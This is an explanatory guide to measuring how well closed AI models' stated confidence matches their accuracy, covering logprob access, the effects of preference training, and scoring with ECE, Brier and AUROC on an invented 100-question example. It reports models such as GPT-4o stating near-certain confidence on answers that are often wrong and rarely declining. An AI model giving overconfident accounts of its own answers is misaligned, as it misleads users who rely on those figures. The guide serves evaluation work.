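# Calibrating the stated confidence of closed AI models without access to their weights

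## Calibration, stated confidence and what a closed API shows

Calibration is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. The idea dates back at least to 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts. It also applies to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because a user can ask a model for both an answer and the probability that the answer is right.

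Many widely used models are closed, meaning that the company that makes them does not release their weights, the billions of numbers that determine what a model writes. Instead, the company sells access through an API, a programming interface that takes text in and sends text back. Customers have black-box access, so they can read the replies but cannot inspect or change the model. They have to judge from the replies alone whether the model's stated confidence is reliable.

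*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Suppose a user puts this question to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, asks for a best guess with a confidence as a percentage, and gets back "Michio Sugeno, 95%". The name is correct, but what would make the 95% accurate?

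### Calibration and discrimination

A single answer cannot show whether its stated confidence is correct. Sugeno either received the award or did not, and a right answer fits a stated confidence of 60% as well as it fits 95%. The figure can only be judged across a group of answers. If 95% of the answers to which GPT-4o attaches 95% confidence are right, that figure is correct, and if the share of right answers matches the stated confidence at every level the model uses, the model is calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers and is separate from accuracy.

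A model's measured overconfidence depends heavily on the questions it is asked, so a figure for GPT-4o's overconfidence is incomplete unless it names the question set. SimpleQA is hard by design, since its question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the set correctly. On 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, an older and easier trivia set, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an accuracy of 85%. At these accuracies, a model that stated 95% confidence in every answer would be overconfident by 10 percentage points on TriviaQA and by about 57 on SimpleQA.

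A model's stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a user decide which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Discrimination can also exist without calibration. A model might get half its answers right, stating 99% confidence in every right answer and 90% in every wrong one. Those figures are badly off as probabilities, but a user who noticed the pattern could catch every error by flagging answers below 95%. A user who has some questions with known answers can often correct confidence figures that are too high or too low. If a model states 70% for every answer, however, no relabelling will separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

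GPT-4o's stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones on one task but not on another. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on a test of causal judgement, GPT-4o was right on 80% of the questions where it gave high confidence and on 60% of those where it gave less than 95%. This discrimination is modest, and it occurs near the top of the scale, where a casual reader would take 90% and 95% to mean much the same. On a test of formal fallacies in the same study, GPT-4o gave every answer a confidence of 100, so its confidence could not discriminate at all. The TriviaQA work found an AUC of 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

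### Three signals a user might have

The 95% beside Sugeno's name is stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, which is a probability that the model writes as part of its reply. Asking for it requires only one extra line in the request and works with any model that returns text. But the model generates the number the same way it generates the name, and nothing forces the number to match the chance that the answer is correct. Wei and colleagues plotted stated confidence against accuracy on SimpleQA for several OpenAI models. Stated confidence was informative, because accuracy rose with it, but accuracy was well below the stated level.

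Token probabilities come from a step earlier in the process. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

If the answer "Michio Sugeno" took three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, its overall probability would be their product, 0.53. Long answers score low merely because they multiply more factors, so researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. In this example, the cube root gives 0.81. An API that exposes these probabilities returns their logarithms, called logprobs, and may add "top logprobs", the logprobs of the most likely alternatives at each position.

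The 0.53 is the probability of one particular wording of the answer. "Sugeno", "Michio Sugeno" and "It was Michio Sugeno" all give the same answer, but the model splits the probability among them because they are different sequences. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter, which is why much of the research on token probabilities uses them.

The remaining signal is agreement. The user asks the same question many times, with the model's randomness switched on, and counts how often the most common answer appears. If "Michio Sugeno" appears in 70 of 100 replies, the agreement is 70%. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and found that accuracy rose with agreement in every model they tested. For o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, the two were roughly equal. Agreement needs no special access, but the user pays for every repeat. It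 is also the usual substitute when token probabilities are unavailable. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) estimated the probabilities of closed models from ten samples per question and used another model to judge whether two differently worded answers meant the same thing.

People also judge a model's confidence by whether it hedges or refuses to answer. For GPT-4o, this is weak evidence on short factual questions. It declined to answer only 1.0% of SimpleQA questions and got 60.8% wrong, so users can't rely on it to say when it doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested alongside it, declined 35.0% and got 36.1% wrong.

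### How training on preferences spoils token probabilities

Token probabilities look like the most direct of these signals, and they are often very good when a model has completed only its first stage of training. Developers build a model such as GPT-4 in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and write replies that people like. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer.

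The two training stages push the model's probabilities in different directions. Suppose that a certain sentence continues with A in 70% of cases and with B in 30%, and that the model gives A the probability p. Pre-training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next, so the average penalty is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.7, the true frequency. Statisticians call a penalty proper when matching the true frequency minimises it. Now suppose that human raters give A an average reward of 0.7 and B an average of 0.3. The expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1, when the model writes A every time. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the pre-trained model, so p may not reach 1, but the reward still pushes it in that direction. Tian and colleagues explain the effect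 by saying that the training favours concentrating probability on the preferred answer over matching how often each answer occurs.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the historical source for the effect in a commercial model. OpenAI grouped GPT-4's answer options on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by the probability the model gave them, and plotted the accuracy in each group. Probability and accuracy generally matched for the pre-trained model, but the match was significantly worse for the post-trained model, which was the version customers could use. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, so post-training apparently worsened the model's calibration without removing much of its knowledge.

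Later work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, narrows down the cause. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the pre-trained base, a version fine-tuned on example replies, and a version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two, both trained with a proper loss, were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same split on Qwen3-4B, where fine-tuning on examples cut the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and a reinforcement learning method made confidence less reliable. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) traces the overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which preference training tends to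 suppress the less favoured answers. Whether post-training harms calibration thus seems to depend on what it rewards.

The probabilities are still useful despite the damage. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that on practice material for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right 55% of the time. GPT-4o has a different problem. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that it returned a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and that GPT-4o mini did so on 45.7%. No threshold can separate right from wrong answers within these groups because they all have the same confidence.

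### What the vendors expose

Whether a user can see token probabilities at all is up to the vendor, and access has shrunk. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, sets out the position for the main closed models:

| Model | Release | Logprobs returned? | Most top logprobs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
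| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | In some configurations | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | In some configurations | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | – |
| All Claude models | – | No | – |

Users have had to find out by trial and error which configurations return logprobs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from March 2026, one user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token but gave a server error on any request for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. In a separate thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that the list of alternatives came back empty whenever the request also specified a fixed data format for the output, as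 many businesses' requests do.

For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI restricts logprobs according to reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model works through a problem before it replies. In its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the logprob parameters from any request with reasoning effort other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they return no logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, and the restriction doesn't apply to them when reasoning is off. The same rule prevents users from setting the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. A user can still put a question to GPT-6 Astra 20 times and count the answers, but only at the level of randomness OpenAI has chosen.

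Google introduced logprobs for Gemini and then withdrew them from newer models within months. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. They also worked for a time on the previews of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro, according to the developer who posted *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* after requests began to fail. In August 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told it was "WAI" (working as intended) for all the 3.X models. The reply did not cover Gemini 4. The safest way to check that model is to send a test request, because Vertex returns an explicit error if the model doesn't support logprobs. No Claude model from Anthropic had ever returned logprobs as of Hsiao's survey in September 2026.

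Stated confidence and agreement are therefore the signals that a user can keep using from one vendor to another and from one year to the next.

### GPT-4o's retirement, and why its results still matter

OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that it did. The model remains in the API, but OpenAI's deprecation schedule now sets 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the two remaining snapshots (fixed, dated versions), gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. GPT-4.1 shuts down the same day, leaving no OpenAI model in Hsiao's table that returns logprobs without conditions.

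OpenAI is also closing self-serve fine-tuning, the service that let customers train a private copy of a model on their own examples without seeing the weights. New customers lost access on 7 May 2026, and organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until their base model shuts down, which is eight days away for those built on GPT-4o. Anyone who hoped to use this service to train an OpenAI model to state better-calibrated confidences will have to work with the request and the output instead.

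A model due to be retired within weeks is still worth studying, partly because its main fault persists in newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems from six AI labs, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, with a stated confidence of about 98 and an accuracy of about 82%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its numbers more widely and came close to calibration when the evidence was clean. Newer models are not reliably better calibrated, even within one company's range. When Hsiao used a plain prompt to ask models whether a source supported a claim, the calibration error was 8.0% for GPT-4o, 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 12.7% for GPT-5.4.

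A calibration procedure that needs only questions, replies and known answers can be run on both GPT-4o and GPT-6 Luna, but a correction fitted to one may not be right for the other. Users also cannot count on vendors to publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. OpenAI's 2023 calibration plot for GPT-4 remains a rare exception.

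## Building a test and scoring the stated confidences

A calibration test needs questions with known answers, the model's answers to them, and the confidence the model stated for each answer. The usual scores use two numbers per question: the stated confidence p, a fraction between 0 and 1, and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a company puts 100 questions to GPT-4o and gets the results below. The figures are invented, but stated confidences typically do fall on a few high, round numbers.

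| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 90% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 71 | 71% |

The mean confidence is 90% and the accuracy is 71%, so GPT-4o is overconfident by 19 percentage points on this test. A poor choice of questions, a careless run or a bad grader could each have moved that figure by several points.

### Choosing the questions

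The test questions should resemble those the model will get in use. For a support tool, customer enquiries that staff have already resolved would be a good source. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show that good calibration on a whole set of questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on its parts. In their extreme case, the subset of questions the model gets wrong, accuracy is zero, so any confidence above zero is too high. Confidence can also be miscalibrated on the parts that matter to a company, such as questions about one product line or in one language.

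The difference is large in the case of language. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open-weight models on a multiple-choice exam in English and 16 African languages. Token probability was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 82% of the time in English but only 60% in the African languages. The gap almost closed when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, to match the accuracy in the African languages. Confidence was also a poor guide to correctness on hard English questions, which the result for the full English set had hidden.

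Hard questions raise measured overconfidence, as the comparison of SimpleQA with TriviaQA showed, and easy ones can turn it into underconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, and found that mean confidence was 88% while accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles and, with one exception, underconfident on easier science and reading questions. To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, the researchers gave each model a person's sex and current age and asked it to guess the age at which the person would die. The model also stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real probability from US life tables. Between the 1-year and 20-year margins, the models' average stated probability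 rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, a smaller increase than that in the real probability, which rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

Easy sets also contain too few errors to measure discrimination. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly on 99 trivia questions. But DeepSeek answered 90.9% of them correctly, so the result depends on only nine wrong answers. A company should mix easy and hard questions in roughly the proportions it expects in use, and report results for each difficulty level as well as overall.

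The test should also avoid questions picked because the model failed them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, required contributors to try each question on several models, including GPT-4o, before submitting it. A question with a free-form answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. GPT-4o then answered 2.7% of the finished set correctly, with a calibration error of 89%. This is useful evidence of how GPT-4o behaves on questions that are too hard for it, but the filter had already removed most of the questions on which its confidence would have been justified. A company that builds its test from complaints about the model's mistakes selects questions in the same way.

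The model may also have seen the answers to public questions in training. Michael and colleagues consider this likely for the science set they used. Memorised answers raise accuracy, so they could explain part of the underconfidence found there. Suppose that ten of GPT-4o's 71 right answers in the company's test were memorised, and that it would miss ten similar but unseen questions while stating the same confidence. Its overconfidence in use would then be 29 points, not 19. Writing new questions and keeping them private avoids the problem. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for a 200-question benchmark, and accept that outsiders therefore can't check individual questions.

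### Running the model

The company should request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The general name "gpt-4o" can point to a different version next month, and the company then couldn't tell whether a change in the score came from the model or from something it had altered itself. Tian and colleagues identified one of their models only as "gpt-3.5-turbo, accessed in June 2023", so others can't be sure they are testing the same version.

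The log should contain the full prompt, the temperature, the reasoning effort, the limit on output length, the date and the complete reply. With the replies saved, the company can fix a faulty grader later without paying for a new run. The answer and its confidence should come from the same reply. Grimbly used one prompt to read token probabilities and another to ask for a stated confidence. The two prompts produced the same choice on only 44.6% to 90.0% of questions in the African languages, depending on the model. Scoring the confidence from one prompt against the answer from the other would therefore often have paired the confidence with a different answer from the one it referred to.

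Repeating a test shows how much the results vary because of the model's own randomness. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran their 200 questions three times at a temperature of 1.0. GPT-5 at low reasoning effort had an average calibration error of 0.078, with a standard deviation of 0.027 between runs. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.141, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A single run could easily have made GPT-5's calibration error look a third higher or lower than it was.

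Repeating questions does not make up for having too few of them. Asking 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 replies, but the replies to one question tend to be right or wrong together. Any estimate of uncertainty should therefore treat the question as the unit, as Grimbly does by keeping all replies to a question together when resampling.

### Grading the answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade. For free-form answers, an exact text match would reject "Sugeno" if the reference is "Michio Sugeno", so Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 grade those answers. Model graders are now common and need the same care as the model under test. *Humanity's Last Exam* used a dated snapshot of OpenAI's o3-mini as its grader and instructed it to compare each answer with the reference without attempting the problem.

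Grading errors change the measured calibration. Suppose the company's grader rejects five right answers because of their wording. Accuracy falls from 71% to 66%, and overconfidence rises from 19 points to 24, although GPT-4o's answers are the same. A lenient grader that accepts five wrong answers would instead lower overconfidence to 14 points. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how far the expected calibration error can move when outcomes and confidences change. If only the outcomes change, the limit is the share of outcomes that changed. A grader that mislabels 5% of answers can therefore shift the expected calibration error by at most 5 points. By checking a random sample of grades by hand, a company can estimate its grader's error rate and thus how far off its result might be.

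The reference answers can be wrong too. In an audit of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the estimated rate of disagreement among experts was 15.4%, even after the organisers had revised or removed questions. Faulty references at that rate could not explain GPT-4o's 89% calibration error, but they could explain all of the measured error in a test where the model is only slightly overconfident. The answers most worth rechecking are those that the model gave with high confidence and the grader marked wrong, because they affect the scores most and are the most likely to have a faulty reference.

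### Four scores and the 100 answers

Signed overconfidence is the simplest score. It is the mean stated confidence minus the accuracy, or, over N questions:

Overconfidence = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

For the 100 answers, this is 0.90 − 0.71 = 0.19. A negative value means underconfidence. The score can hide miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the life-expectancy task of Michael and colleagues, GPT-4o's mean confidence was 59.8% and its mean score was 54.5%, an overconfidence of only about 5 points, even though the models in general were far too confident at one end of the task and not confident enough at the other.

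Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents some of this cancelling. It sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers n_b in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

With one bin for each stated value, the 100 answers give:

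ECE = 0.60 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.30 × |0.60 − 0.90| + 0.10 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.19

ECE equals the signed overconfidence here because all three groups err in the same direction. When groups err in different directions, ECE is larger. On the life-expectancy task, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.085, while its signed overconfidence was about 0.053. The two were nearly equal in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), where GPT-4o answered questions about tables with a mean confidence of 99.5% and an accuracy of 76.2%. Its signed overconfidence was therefore 0.233, and its ECE was 0.234.

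Papers use the name "calibration error" for several different formulas. Tian and colleagues average the squared gaps, while *Humanity's Last Exam* and Matta and colleagues report the square root of that average, the RMS calibration error. For the 100 answers, the first formula gives 0.0415 and the second gives 0.204. A reader who saw these figures in separate papers might conclude that one model was far better calibrated, even though the answers were identical.

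The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 95% has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.95² = 0.9025. For the 60 answers at 95%, the squared errors sum to 48 × 0.0025 + 12 × 0.9025 = 10.95. The 30 answers at 90% add 9.90 and the 10 at 60% add 2.60, for a total of 23.45. Dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.2345, where lower is better. The 24 wrong answers to which GPT-4o gave 90% or more contribute 20.55 of the 23.45.

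AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Its formula compares the confidence p⁺ of a random right answer with the confidence p⁻ of a random wrong one, and counts a tie as half:

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ × P(p⁺ = p⁻)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The company's 71 right and 29 wrong answers form 2,059 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 906 of them. In 816 of these (48 × 17), a right answer at 95% is paired with a wrong one at 90% or 60%, and in the other 90 (18 × 5), a right answer at 90% is paired with a wrong one at 60%. Another 817 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (906 + 408.5) / 2,059, or about 0.64. Ties make up 40% of the pairs, so the small number of values that GPT-4o uses limits how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones.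 On the table questions, where its stated confidence was almost always near 100%, its AUROC was only 0.522.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would still be 0.64 if GPT-4o had stated 30%, 20% and 10% instead. The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is a different measure, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. It increases with the model's accuracy as well as with its discrimination, so it is not comparable with AUROC.

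### Why a constant can beat the model

Suppose the company replaces all of GPT-4o's stated confidences with 71%. All 100 answers now fall into one bin, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 71%, so the ECE is exactly zero. Matta and colleagues prove that assigning a model's overall accuracy to every answer gives zero ECE for any model and any set of questions. But like the model that always states 70%, this constant confidence has no discrimination. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. A developer who optimised for ECE alone could reach zero by removing all the information from the confidences.

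The Brier score is harder to exploit because it is a proper scoring rule, like the penalty used in pre-training. If an answer is right with probability q and the model states p, the expected cost is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence makes the score worse. For the 60 answers at 95%, q is 0.80, so the average penalty per answer is 0.15² + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.1825. Stating 80% would have reduced it to 0.16.

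The constant still does better than GPT-4o on this score. It costs 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.206, against 0.2345. The reason becomes clear when the score is split in two. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, gives the Brier score as the square of the RMS calibration error plus a "refinement" term, which is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) within groups of equal confidence. For the company's test:

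| | Squared calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's stated confidence | 0.0415 | 0.1930 | 0.2345 |
| Always 71% | 0 | 0.2059 | 0.2059 |

GPT-4o's confidences contain some information, since its refinement term is 0.013 lower than the constant's. But miscalibration adds three times as much to its Brier score as that information removes. Correcting the three values could bring the score down to 0.193 at best, which is better than both the current score and the constant's. A company should report AUROC as well as the Brier score, because the Brier score alone would show the model doing worse than a constant, and the company might give up on its confidences.

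### What bins can hide

Signed errors can still cancel within a bin. Suppose another model gives 20 answers at 90% confidence, all of them right, and 20 at 95%, of which 17 are right. It is underconfident by 10 points at 90% and overconfident by 10 points at 95%. A single bin from 90% to 100% contains all 40 answers, and their mean confidence and accuracy (37/40) are both 92.5%. The measured ECE is therefore zero, but it would be 0.10 with a separate bin for each value. The merged bin also hides the fact that the model is less accurate when it states the higher confidence.

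Papers differ in how many bins they use and how they divide answers among them. Matta and colleagues use 20 bins of equal width, while Grimbly uses 15 bins with equal numbers of answers. Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width plus an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%, which separates claims of certainty from claims of 95%. *AugMix* puts 100 predictions into each bin. On a test of 100 questions, that would leave a single bin, and the result would be the absolute value of the signed overconfidence.

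When confidence scores vary continuously, bins holding equal numbers of answers tend to give more accurate estimates of calibration error than bins of equal width. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found this in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating image classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. Many stated confidences, however, are identical. Dividing the company's 100 answers into ten bins of ten would split the 60 answers at 95% arbitrarily. It is simpler to give each common value its own bin and merge only the rare values with their neighbours.

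Smoothed ECE has no bin edges. It estimates the accuracy at each confidence level from a weighted average of nearby answers, with more weight on closer ones, so a boundary at 90% no longer separates answers at 89% and 91%. The choice of method can change a comparison considerably. In results from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, binned ECE was 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while smoothed ECE was 0.059 and 0.115. Errors can still cancel, because smoothing over a range wider than the 5 points between 90% and 95% can hide the two opposite errors just as the merged bin did.

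Some researchers measure discrimination with meta-d′, which comes from psychology. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) uses a version that takes the shares of right and wrong answers above a chosen confidence threshold, converts each share to a z-score (the matching point on a standard normal curve), and subtracts the z-score for wrong answers from the one for right answers. Of the company's answers, 48 of the 71 right ones and 12 of the 29 wrong ones are above 90%. The z-scores are 0.46 and −0.22, for a meta-d′ of about 0.67, where zero would mean that confidence carried no information. Dai and Wang also divide meta-d′ by d′, a measure of performance on the task itself, to get an efficiency ratio for comparing easy and hard tasks. The result depends on the threshold. They report thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, but 0.95 would yield nothing useful in the company's test because GPT-4o never went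 above it. For comparing prompts on a single set of questions, AUROC is easier to interpret and needs no threshold.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

Some replies contain no usable confidence. The model may refuse, write "fairly sure" where the prompt asked for a number, or reach its output limit before stating a confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports discarding 17% of responses on average because the answer or the confidence could not be extracted. When this many are missing, the rule for handling them can affect the results as much as the choice of score.

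Suppose that the company had in fact asked 110 four-option questions, and that GPT-4o refused ten of them. Researchers have used all three of the following rules:

| Rule for the ten refusals | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.19 | 0.235 | 0.64 |
| Pick an option at random and record 25% | 0.17 | 0.230 | 0.69 |
| Count them as wrong and record 100% | 0.26 | 0.304 | 0.47 |

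The middle row assumes that a quarter of the random picks are right. On the same replies, GPT-4o's confidence looks moderately informative under one rule and worse than a coin toss under another.

Dropping unusable replies is the most common practice, and the published scoring code of *AssertBench* (2025) does it automatically. This inflates the score of a model that refuses mostly when it would have been wrong, and it can greatly change the test. Michael and colleagues dropped unreadable replies and then kept only the questions that all eleven models had answered in a usable form, which cut their set of 230 logic questions to 86. They also removed 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had not decided in advance how to score them, even though these replies expressed the low confidence that the test was meant to detect.

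When a model refuses to answer, ffrench-Constant and colleagues record chance-level confidence so that refusing hard questions doesn't improve its score. This has the opposite drawback of crediting the model with a well-calibrated number it never stated, which is why both ECE and AUROC improve in the table. The rule also has no obvious equivalent for free-form questions, where the chance of guessing correctly is close to zero.

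The grading prompt for *Humanity's Last Exam* has the grader record a confidence of 100% whenever a reply doesn't state one. That might be reasonable if users take an unqualified answer as a confident one. But it gives a model that declines to answer because it doesn't know the same score as one that invents an answer and states 100% confidence in it. Grimbly measured the effect on real data by adding the failed replies back in as wrong answers. When they were assigned the model's average confidence, ECE rose by 0.029 in the African languages and 0.051 in English. When they were assigned 100%, it rose by 0.039 and 0.056. Because English was affected more, the rule changed the comparison between languages as well as the level of the error.

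The best rule for scoring replies with no stated confidence depends on what will happen to them in use. If the company's software will send every refusal to a member of staff, a refusal is not a confident error, so it makes sense to drop refusals from the calibration scores and report how often they occur. If the software will show the answer without a number, users may well take it at face value, so it is more honest to enter the confidence as 100%. Either way, the company should choose the rule before seeing the results, publish the share of missing confidences, and calculate the scores under a second rule to check whether the conclusion changes. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) similarly reports the share of readable confidences for every combination of model, dataset and prompt, and excludes combinations below 80% from its averages.

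### How many questions are enough

A different set of 100 questions would have produced different scores. The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate this variation. It draws 100 answers at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculates the score. It does this thousands of times (Dai and Wang use 10,000), and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The table shows approximate 95% intervals for the company's test and for a test of 1,000 questions with the same proportions. These intervals come from large-sample formulas that closely match the bootstrap's results.

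| Score | Value | Interval at 100 questions | Interval at 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.22 |
| Brier score | 0.235 | 0.16 to 0.31 | 0.21 to 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.67 |

With 100 questions, the company can be fairly sure that GPT-4o is overconfident, but the excess could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 28 points. The company can check the width of this interval by hand for signed overconfidence, which is nearly the same as ECE in this case. The standard error is the square root of (Brier score − overconfidence²) / N, or √((0.2345 − 0.0361) / 100) = 0.045, and the interval extends about two standard errors each way. Ten times as many questions would make it about three times narrower. To estimate overconfidence to within 5 points, the company would need about 300 questions, and to within 3 points, about 850.

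The constant's advantage in the earlier comparison could also be due to chance. Its Brier score was better by 0.029, but the standard error of that difference on 100 questions is 0.019. On 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.006, and a difference of the same size would be convincing.

ECE also comes out too high on small tests. Chance makes the accuracy in each bin a little higher or lower than its true value, and since ECE ignores the sign, these deviations add up. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 60 of every 100 answers at 95% confidence, 30 at 90% and 10 at 60%, its true ECE is zero, but its measured ECE would average about 0.04 on a test of 100 questions and about 0.01 on 1,000. Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it matters most when a developer is trying to show that a correction has worked. Bootstrapping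 doesn't remove the bias, because each resample tends to overestimate ECE too.

A perfectly calibrated model can thus get an ECE of 0.03 or 0.05 on 100 questions. In the test on 99 trivia questions, the ECE of the stated confidences was 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Claude Sonnet, so neither result shows miscalibration, and the gap is too small to rank the two models.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias, shows on real data that expected calibration error (ECE) is lower on average and varies less when measured on more questions. In repeated random samples from a set of 771 questions, the average ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 questions to 0.252 with 100 and 0.240 with 500, while the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.026 and then 0.008. The last figure understates how much ECE would vary across new sets of 500 questions, because samples of 500 from a pool of 771 overlap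 heavily.

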